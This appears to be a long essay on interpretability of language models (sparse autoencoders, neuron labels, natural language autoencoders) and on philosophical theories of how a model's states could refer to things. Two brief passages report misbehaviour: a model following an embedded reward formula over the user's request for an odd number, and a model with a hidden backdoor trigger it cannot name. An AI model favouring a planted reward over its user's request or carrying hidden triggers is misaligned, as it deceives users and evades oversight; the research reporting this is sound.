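Suppose the vectors have two entries and the dictionary has three features, "blue" at (1, 0), "square" at (0, 1) and "blue square" at (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) perfectly as 3 times "blue" plus 4 times "square", or as 5 times "blue square". If S is the sum of the strengths, the first reconstruction adds 7λ to the loss and the second adds 5λ, so the loss is lower with "blue square". This is true even if the network that produced the activation handles colour and shape separately.

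The loss also does not reward features that people can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers choose the layer, the text, the dictionary size and the value of λ. After training, someone still has to work out what each feature responds to.

### Labels and their scores

Researchers have found millions of features in a single model, so they usually have a language model write the labels. The language model receives the passages in which a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. Researchers then score the label by how well a model can use it to predict whether the feature is active in other passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the test used 100 passages in which the feature was active and 100 in which it was not,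 and the average score was 0.72 out of 1.

Suppose a feature is active on 200 tokens of a text, and its label is "vehicles". The label picks out 120 tokens, and the feature is active on 100 of them. Precision is the share of the label's tokens on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's activations that the label covers:

precision = 100 / 120 = 0.83

recall = 100 / 200 = 0.50

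Someone who checks only words for vehicles will think the label is good, but it leaves half of the activations unexplained.

We can infer different things about the feature's content from these other 100 activations, depending on where they occur. Suppose 40 are on lifts and escalators, 30 are on stretchers and wheelbarrows, and 30 weak ones are on commas. The label "things that carry people or loads" would cover 170 of the 200 activations, which raises recall to 0.85. But it would also apply to bridges, shelves and rucksacks, where the feature is inactive. If it applies to 340 tokens in total, precision falls to 0.50.

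We could also label the feature with a list, such as "vehicles, lifts, escalators, stretchers, wheelbarrows and some commas". A long enough list would get a perfect score on this text, but it wouldn't help us predict whether the feature will respond to a conveyor belt. Like a definition of "game" that joins the traits of different games with "or", it covers the known occurrences without identifying what connects them.

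The choice of passages also affects the score. Suppose a label correctly picks out half of the passages in which its feature is active and wrongly picks out 1% of the others. On 100 passages of each kind, it classifies about 149 of the 200 correctly, a score of 0.745, which is slightly better than Paulo and Belrose's average. But if the feature is active in only four of every thousand passages, then among a million passages the label picks out 2,000 correctly and 9,960 wrongly, so its precision is about 17%.

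Even a high score doesn't show whether a label describes what a feature does or something that merely accompanies it. Šekrst and Geld say the OpenAI researchers who automated the labelling of neurons acknowledged this limit. To distinguish the two cases, researchers intervene on the feature. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations and observe how the output changes.

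Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and reaches its highest values only for this bridge. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature, the model named the bridge as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. This shows that amplifying the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but it shows less about what the feature does at its normal strength.

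Šekrst and Geld prefer an experiment on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature labelled "Texas" was active before the model output "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model output "Sacramento". If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have had this effect. However, the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, and analysing a single prompt took a lot of work. Researchers also have to decide in advance what effect to expect if a label is correct.

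### One neuron, three concepts

Before researchers had sparse autoencoders for language models, they often tried to interpret single neurons. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this could be very misleading. They searched several bodies of text for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer.

| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences were like | Apparent concept |
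|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Asking what a song by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash means | The meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia | Starting with a date, such as the day an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber | Historical events |
| Novels | Someone takes a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket | Pulling things out |

Other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four bodies of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which don't correspond to any neuron. Two people looked at sets of ten top sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions. For sentences drawn at random, the figure was 14%.

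They explain this partly by the geometry of the space. Sentences from each source lie in their own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. Most people in Italy's northernmost towns speak German, and Australia's northernmost towns are tropical, but "north" means neither "German-speaking" nor "tropical". The annotators also made mistakes. Much of neuron 221's apparent content came from the choice of text, so we shouldn't conclude that the neuron has a rich content made up of songs, dates and pockets.

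Neurons tied to predicting one particular token may be easier to interpret. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that these neurons are more likely to behave consistently, and its examples for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

### When the dictionary changes

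The features of a sparse autoencoder often look easier to interpret than neurons, but they depend on the size of the dictionary. One small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text, an effect known as feature splitting.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only make finer divisions. They took dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features and added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that made the reconstruction worse mostly duplicated what the smaller dictionary already had, while one that improved it supplied information the dictionary lacked. They found features of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries had missed some of the information in the activations.

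Leask and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the feature directions of other sparse autoencoders. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and they are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists.

Another problem is absorption, in which a general feature is inactive in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L, which may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Absorption could also explain why our feature was inactive on 20 tokens that fit its label. If those tokens all referred to ambulances, and ambulances had their own feature, we would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't treat ambulances as vehicles.

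Paulo and Belrose kept the model, the training text and the dictionary size the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's initial weights. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller model Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features appeared in only one dictionary. Some of the unshared features had good labels. The label for one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, but the other dictionary had no similar feature.

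Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated what the unshared features do. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature from one reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Many features appeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The higher average is less surprising given Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders share more features when the model or the dictionary is smaller.

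The features that almost never reappeared were mostly about the surface of the text, such as punctuation or fragments of words. Because they were also active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature. Even so, removing the unstable features affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. However, the unstable features together spanned much the same space from one run to the next. Different runs apparently divided that space into features in different ways.

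### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts may not fit a list of separate directions. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Other researchers have proposed that concepts can lie on curved surfaces, known as representation manifolds.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51.4° apart, and a feature points towards Monday. The feature's strength for each day is the cosine of that day's angle from Monday.

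| Day | Feature pointing at Monday | Feature pointing between Saturday and Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.22 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | −1 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.62 |
| Friday | −0.90 | 0.22 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | 0.90 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.90 |

A sparse autoencoder doesn't allow negative strengths, so the first feature would be active on Monday and, more weakly, on Tuesday and Sunday. The weaker activations come from where those days lie on the circle, but someone who labels the feature "Monday" might treat them as noise. The feature has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish them by itself.

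Another run might produce the second feature, which we would probably label "weekend". The similarity between the two directions is 0.22, far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match, so the two features would count as different even though both runs found the same circle. This is a simple case of what Gerasimov and colleagues found, and they cite work arguing that we should expect it for concepts with more than one dimension.

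The circle alone doesn't show how the model uses the days, but according to Pierucci and colleagues, there is evidence that models use the circle for modular arithmetic, such as finding the day three days after Friday. If so, the important fact about "Friday" is its position relative to the other days, which a list of labelled features would leave out.

### Turning activations into English

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that doesn't use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They adapt two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation vector *h* in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second reads the description, but not *h*, and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions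 that help the second:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

where ĥ is the second copy's attempt. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the loss is 3 and the average guess has an error of 10, the fraction is 0.7. For three Claude models it came to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This still requires human input. The first copy wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. A penalty then kept the descriptions close to that style, because the loss alone would not rule out an unreadable code.

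The descriptions can reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The descriptions also contained many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details. Removing true statements from a description worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to be a good test of whether a single statement was true.

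Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that the description is correct. At a party, "the man drinking champagne" may lead you to the right man even if his glass contains sparkling water. Similarly, the second copy could learn to reconstruct an activation from a description that is consistently wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstruction got only slightly worse when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. This is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are correct, because paraphrasing or translating a false description preserves its meaning.

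Intervention gives stronger support. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation suggested that the model would rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. Replacing the original activation with the one from the edited description had no effect in this model.

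In another experiment, a message asked the model for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the edited versions, it gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might instead represent an instruction or be a tendency to produce a certain output, and that either would respond to the edit in the same way. The experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not that the state is a belief.

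*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the descriptions can bring out information a model doesn't state when asked. It tested whether the model Qwen3-8B could judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of a student from a piece of writing. The model did better with descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. The activations may therefore contain more than the model's direct answers show. But the part that writes the descriptions is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could draw conclusions that go beyond the activation.

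*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports, based on word-analogy tests, that the translation into English has a compositional structure. But each natural language autoencoder in the Claude experiments covers a single layer and describes one position in the text at a time. It doesn't show the shape of a representation, such as the circle of weekdays, or how the model combines information across layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger.

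### States a model can put into words

In July 2026, another group at Anthropic measured how much of a model's activity has a connection with words it could say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by calculating how a small change in an activation at one layer would change the model's final vector, at the same point in the text and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J, and then use the model's own output step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

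scores = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to convert its final vector into token scores, and "norm" rescales the vector first. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" scored highest at several layers.

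Each token has a corresponding direction. The J-space consists of all activations that are sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

To find out what this small part does, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They scaled all the changes to the same size and counted how often the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

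| What the researchers exchanged | New concept among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The tokens' own directions | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The outside part had no effect once it was prevented from influencing the J-space at later layers. So a state can be strongly associated with a concept and still have almost no influence on whether the model names it.

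The part outside the J-space may still affect what the model does. In another experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When researchers asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared among the leading words at several points in the passage. When they asked only for the next word, "adjective" didn't appear, but the model still supplied an adjective. It apparently used the property without having its name available. According to Anthropic's summary, models also speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar when researchers block the J-space.

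In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would need an extension to find one expressed by a phrase, such as "mobility scooter". Its results also show why a share of variance is a poor measure of content. If 6–7% of the variance has most of the influence on the model's reports, the 20–40% that natural language autoencoders fail to reconstruct could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

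### Missed content, noise or the wrong unit

These results may mean that labels capture only part of what a state is about, or that the rest is noise, a fault of the method, or a sign that researchers have chosen the wrong unit. Each reading is right about some of the evidence. Leask and colleagues' larger dictionaries recovered information that smaller ones had missed, and the model that supplied an adjective was using something that its leading words didn't name. But neuron 221 seemed to have three concepts mainly because researchers had looked at different texts. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a study that got plausible labels from networks with random, untrained weights, so a good label doesn't prove that a state has content.

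The features that change with the random seed are harder to classify. Individually, they look like noise because they don't reappear under other seeds, and they have little effect, but together they span a space that does reappear. The most likely explanation is that the individual feature is the wrong unit of analysis. The method still fails to capture something, but giving each feature a longer label wouldn't fix that.

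We could test the label "vehicles" by checking whether the feature's activations on lifts and stretchers recur with another seed, whether removing them changes the model's predictions in those passages, and whether "things that carry people or loads" predicts how the feature responds to words we haven't tried. If so, the label was too narrow. We can reasonably ignore the activations on commas if they fail these tests.

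These tests assume that content belongs to features. This conflicts with Fintan Mallory's view, in his blog post *Formats of representation in large language models*, that a language model has no single kind of vehicle for content. He holds that both a network's weights and its activations can carry content. Directions can represent things, as can the distances between activations. Attention compares words with one another, which makes information in the relations between their vectors available to the rest of the network. An autoencoder that handles one activation at a time can't pick up these relations.

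Mallory adds that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if the system's operations use it. If the vehicles for the days of the week lay in a circle but nothing in the model depended on their positions, the circle would not represent the order of the days. His pluralism therefore doesn't allow researchers to count a pattern in a network as content unless they find an operation that uses it.

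Showing that a state affects the output may not be enough either. A headlight goes out if we remove its fuse, but the fuse isn't about the headlight. Sprevak and Fallon report that John Krakauer and William Ramsey make this kind of objection to claims about representations in the brain. A state that merely passes on a cause, which they call a causal mediator, could explain and predict just as much. They argue that the standard of evidence should depend on how higher-level operations use the state.

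Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature doesn't meet this standard, because a simple trigger for talk about the bridge could have the same effect. The Dallas experiment does better. The model gave California's capital instead of just talking about California, so a later step must have used the changed internal state to look up the answer. Anthropic similarly reports that a model with "France" in its J-space can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This is good evidence that the internal state functions as a representation in the model's processing, but it doesn't yet show when that state would be mistaken. If the "Texas" feature also became active for a town in Oklahoma, we would face the same choice as with the frog that responds to bees.

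## How an internal state could refer to things outside the system

Suppose a language model trained only on text has an internal state that becomes active whenever uranium comes up. Researchers can trace what the state does inside the model and still not know whether it is about uranium, only about the way people write about uranium, or about nothing. Like the model, most people have never been near uranium, but they can still think about it. An explanation of how people do this might also apply to the model.

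### Twin Earth and arthritis

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks and feels exactly like ours. The liquid in its rivers and taps is clear and drinkable, and people there call it "water", but it consists of a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the same things would have happened in the heads of a woman on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth when they used the word. But if the woman from Earth travelled to Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and said "That's water", she would be wrong, because her word applies to the liquid on Earth and her double's word applies to XYZ. Since the two women are the same inside, what is inside them doesn't determine the word's extension, the set of things it applies to.

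Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think chemists discovered what water was without changing the meaning of the word. They consider it obviously wrong that "water" applied to both liquids until chemists narrowed its meaning. The story can easily be retold about a substance that isn't in the women's bodies, which avoids the objection that they can't be exact doubles because human bodies are mostly water.

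A more serious reply is that both women think of a clear liquid that people drink, and both go to the tap when they are thirsty. Some philosophers call what their thoughts have in common narrow content, and use it to explain behaviour. Putnam's argument is compatible with narrow content. It shows only that narrow content is not enough to determine what the word applies to.

In 1979, Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts, using a case that doesn't depend on chemistry. A man has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and knows a good deal about it. He believes he also has it in his thigh. When his doctor tells him that only joints can have arthritis, he accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his leg.

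Burge then imagines that the man's life had been the same up to that visit, down to the states of his brain, but that the people around him used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community his belief would have been true. It would also have been about a different condition, since nobody there singles out arthritis. The man is internally the same in both situations, yet he has a false belief in one and a true belief in the other, so they can't be the same belief.

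The man in Burge's arthritis example concludes that he was wrong about his leg, rather than insisting that he has what *he* calls arthritis. This fits badly with the idea that he had a private concept all along, which covered thighs as well as joints. If he had, his belief would have been true in both situations, and he would have been wrong only about the English word. Burge's argument also covers words like "vehicle" that don't name a natural substance. A woman who thinks only things with engines are vehicles can find out that she was wrong about vehicles, because she means by the word what other people mean by it.

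Putnam's and Burge's arguments don't depend on anything special about brains. Suppose Twin Earth's internet matches ours letter for letter, but reactors there run on a different metal, also called "uranium". A laboratory on each planet trains a model on the same letters in the same way, and the two models end up with identical weights. If their "uranium" states are about metals at all, they are about different metals. Nobody could discover this by inspecting the weights, because nothing inside the models fully determines what the states are about. But both arguments begin with people who already have thoughts about water and arthritis, so they can't show that a model's states have content in the first place. To show that, we need to know what kind of connection with the outside world is enough to give a state content.

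### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may be connected to things in the world even if the model has processed only text. They imagine ants crawling through sand that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern is not about anyone. Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads the same sentence in a very short article and texts it to a friend. His message is false, since the proof was Gödel's, but it is about Peano. Luke knows nothing else about Peano but, as in Kripke's story of Gödel and Schmitt, he can still refer to him, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

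A model trained on that article got the name from the same source. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think it is a mistake to argue that a model receives only the form of language and that form can't determine reference. The model receives words that people have used to refer, and the history of those words may fix what they refer to, even if the model has no access to that history.

Speakers can also defer to living experts. In another of Putnam's examples, someone who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. She has said something false, because she uses "beech" for whatever the experts call beeches.

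On this account, the model's word "uranium" refers to uranium because people have passed the word on since the chemist Martin Klaproth introduced it in 1789. But the sample Klaproth named was a black powder that he mistook for a new metal, and it was in fact uranium oxide. The word still means the element rather than the oxide, presumably because Klaproth was trying to name the element. So what a word refers to depends on someone's intentions as well as its history, at least at the start of the chain.

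Mandelkern and Linzen think that the central question in deciding whether a model's words refer is whether the model belongs to a linguistic community. They offer a preliminary argument that it does, based on chatbots' ordinary use of language, but don't claim to have proved that its words refer. They report that Patrick Butlin thinks externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever agree that models' words refer, but believe that the standard externalist theories are too biased towards humans to explain why.

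Membership may also require an intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam expected a speaker to intend to refer to the same stuff as other people, and that it is controversial whether models can represent such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject one demanding version, on which a speaker refers to whatever fits her beliefs, because it would mean that Luke was talking about Gödel. A more modest requirement is that the speaker intends to keep using the word as others do.

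Burge's example of the patient suggests a test for that. When his doctor corrected him, the patient gave up his claim that he had arthritis in his thigh and didn't insist that he meant something else by the word. We could correct a model's use of "arthritis" and check whether it revises its conclusions about a patient or just changes the word. We would also have to check that it resists bad corrections, because a model that gives way to anyone who contradicts it isn't deferring to experts.

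In an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept the argument from history for a narrow class of expressions, such as the name "Peano", but deny that it extends to reference in general. This limit seems fair. The phrase "the uranium that the inspectors missed" may have no history of its own, because it may never have occurred before, and whoever uses it has to connect it with a particular batch of metal. The word "uranium" works more like a name.

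A more radical internalism does without outside objects. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* cites William Rapaport's observation that when we expect a symbol to be grounded in an external object, we find another internal symbol. This may be true of how people process language, but as a theory of reference it faces the permutation argument, since we can exchange all the outside objects without changing any relation among the symbols.

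### Whether a word needs an intention behind it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning. In their view, an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models can't plausibly have them.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she had the animal in mind, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently. Another example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red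 glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model outputs these sentences without intending one of the readings, there is no fact about what it has said.

"Uranium" is not ambiguous in this way, so they also need a general argument. A string of letters has meaning only by convention, and conventions differ. In Canada a boot is something to wear, while in Britain it may also be the luggage space of a car. To know what a speaker means by *any* word, we have to know which conventions she is following, and they argue that this depends on her intention. They don't think intentions are enough. A speaker in Toronto can't mean the back of a car by "boot" if she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her.

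These cases show that something about the speaker has to select one reading, but a model may have something that does this. Attention already moves the vector for an ambiguous word like "bank" to different positions in different sentences. Suppose a model has written "A bat is stuck in the window" and is about to add that it is flapping its wings. If researchers can change one internal state and make the model add instead that the players need it back for their match, that state was selecting the reading.

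Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a state which selects one vector over another doesn't select an animal over a piece of equipment unless the vectors are about those things. That is right, but it makes their argument depend on whether a model's internal states have content. They support their claim about intentions partly by saying that models trained on text have no information about what words refer to. If internal states can be about bats or uranium, the claim loses this support, although models might still lack intentions for other reasons.

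Suppose Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and passes the remark on without knowing whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that her report means whatever the earlier speaker meant, because she defers to that speaker. A language model can't rely on deference for "bat", since it learned the word from millions of people who used it in both senses. Deference is more likely to work for "uranium", which nearly everyone uses for the same metal. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model's reference may be indeterminate because it learned from many communities, but reply that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

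Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from a chatbot's outputs, so their view allows that a student can learn about uranium from one. Their conclusion concerns a model's outputs rather than its internal states. Neurons in our visual system are about edges although nobody intends anything by them, so a model could have an internal state about uranium even if none of its sentences had a literal meaning.

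### Names that a model coins

If all of a model's reference comes from earlier speakers, the model shouldn't be able to refer with a name that no one has used before. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised this problem in 2024. They first defend bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier. On this view, even new sentences could get their meaning from the human texts behind them, but new names for new things are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we could explain these names if models had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. On one theory of mind, interpretationism, a system has such attitudes if they explain its behaviour well.

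Suppose a geologist describes an unknown uranium mineral to a chatbot and asks for a name. The chatbot suggests "corvalite" and uses the name correctly for the rest of the conversation. The geologist had already picked out the mineral, so she may be the one who connects the name to it when she accepts the suggestion. We could then explain how a name with no history refers to the mineral without concluding that the chatbot has intentions.

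A clearer case would involve no human. A model that runs programs might save its notes on the mineral in a file, make up a name for the file, and use that name to open it an hour later. What the system does with the name connects it to that particular file, much as Newell and Simon said of symbols that designate. But this works because the system can act on the file, and it can't act on uranium.

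### States selected for the information they carry

An inherited name might explain how a model's output can refer to something, but it doesn't show that the model has internal states about that thing. A photocopy of a chemistry book contains words that refer to uranium, and nobody thinks the photocopier has states about uranium. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly objects that inherited reference doesn't explain what organisation inside a model allows that reference to guide the model's behaviour.

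Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states can be about the world independently of how people interpret them. This is their vector grounding problem, which applies Harnad's question about symbols to vectors. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "uranium" |
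|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | The model's state and the metal |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and representations of perception or movement | The word and an image of a grey metal |
| Relational | A representation and other linguistic representations | "Uranium" and "radioactive" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Two engineers check that they both mean enriched uranium |
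| Epistemic | A representation and a store of information | The word and a database entry that gives the atomic number as 92 |

Only referential grounding connects representations to something other than more representations. An image of uranium and a database entry about it are both representations, so we can ask how each comes to be about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in inference.

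On one account, referential grounding has two conditions, taken from theories that philosophers developed for animals. A state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must have the state because the state carries that information. Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics, from the Greek word for purpose.

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. A text-only model can carry information about uranium through a longer causal chain. The metal affects instruments, chemists read the instruments and write papers, and the papers affect the model's weights. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium also comes through such a chain. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that the chain is reliable enough, because we constantly talk about things that are absent,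 past or imaginary. This would be a problem if the model's internal state had to indicate that uranium is nearby, but the state may instead carry information about what uranium is like. If the metal had been lighter than water, chemists would have written different things about it, and the model's state would have had different effects.

Carrying information is not enough to give a state content, because every effect carries information about its causes. An account based only on information also leaves no room for error. This is why the system's history matters. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. We therefore say pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that thumps without pumping is defective.

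The same reasoning settles the case of the frog that reacts to both flies and bees, at least if we know enough about its past. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, points out that frogs snap at small black flying things, and that this habit persisted because those things were usually flies, or at any rate food. A frog that snaps at something inedible has therefore failed. If eating bees never helped frogs to survive, the state is about flies and the frog that reacts to a bee is mistaken. (Whether it is about flies or about food is harder to say.)

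### Training for true answers

Training, rather than evolution, strengthens some of a language model's states and weakens others. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. Their example is direct preference optimisation.

Suppose we ask a model whether uranium metal glows. Answer A says that it is a silvery-grey metal that doesn't glow. Answer B says that it glows green, as it does in cartoons. Judges check the facts and prefer A. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

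loss = −log σ(β [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here p(A) is the probability the model now gives to answer A, p₀(A) is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β controls how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, p and p₀ are the same, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves the probability of B, the bracket is log 4. With β = 1, σ is then 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

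After many such comparisons, the states that help the model give true answers persist because they help. Whether an answer about uranium is true depends on uranium, so a state selected this way has a standard of success outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the model needn't be very accurate. It can give false answers and still have states whose function is to track the facts, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

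However, uranium doesn't appear in the loss formula. The loss depends only on which answer the judges preferred, so if they had believed the cartoons, the same training would have favoured B. One could conclude that the states' function is to please judges.

A dog trained to find explosives is in a similar position. Its handler rewards it for stopping at the right suitcases but sometimes makes mistakes. We still say the dog is tracking explosives, not the handler's opinions, because the rewards followed the explosives closely enough to explain what the dog learned. Training can give a model states about uranium in the same way if the judges' preferences follow the facts about uranium. The case is much weaker if the judges seldom check the facts or prefer whatever sounds confident. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a limit of this kind, since they restrict the argument to domains in which training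 stressed accuracy.

Grindrod has objected that this later stage is relatively marginal. Models are already impressive before it, so it would be odd if this stage gave them content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and content are separate, since simple animals have states with content and a system could in principle produce impressive text without any.

Their reply leaves a related difficulty. The model formed its "uranium" state while learning to predict text, and perhaps none of the later comparisons mentioned uranium. Training on questions about rivers and kings may have strengthened a general mechanism for recalling facts, without anything about uranium contributing to the selection of the "uranium" state. Answering this requires the claim that selection for the general mechanism gives a function to the states it uses. That is plausible, since evolution selected our capacity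 to recognise faces and not a separate state for each face. But it goes beyond the simple case in which judges compare two answers about uranium.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether predicting text could be enough by itself for internal states to refer to things outside the system. Their argument starts from the many ways of phrasing the same fact. Suppose there are 40 facts about uranium and 1,000 ways of phrasing each. A network could memorise all 40,000 sentences, or it could store the 40 facts and the 1,000 ways of phrasing them separately. The second method takes far less room and also handles new phrasings, so training should favour states that keep track of the facts. Something like this happened in Othello-GPT, where learning to predict moves produced a representation of the board. But ordinary text, unlike a list of Othello moves, doesn't follow strict rules,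 and it contains jokes, lies and cartoons. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore expect prediction to produce states about the world only in limited domains. For example, a network might form a state about uranium from chemistry tables but not from novels.

### Thermostats, copies and robots

This theory may count too many systems as having internal states that refer to things outside them. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks what distinguishes a language model from a PID controller, a device that keeps an oven or a motor at its target by correcting any deviation. Engineers also choose the controller's internal states because they guide successful behaviour, and in both cases people judge the success.

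One can accept that a thermostat has a state about temperature, since the state carries information about the temperature and exists because it carries that information. This doesn't imply that the thermostat understands anything. The drawback is that having content then takes very little, so finding content in a language model's states would not show that the model is anything like a person.

The thermostat and the model also got their states in different ways. The content of a thermostat's sensor may come from its designer's purpose, as with the coil that detects motors in the park. But nobody put the "uranium" state into the model or decided what it should stand for. Developers set the standard for judging the model's answers, as the handler did for the dog, but the states that met that standard developed through training.

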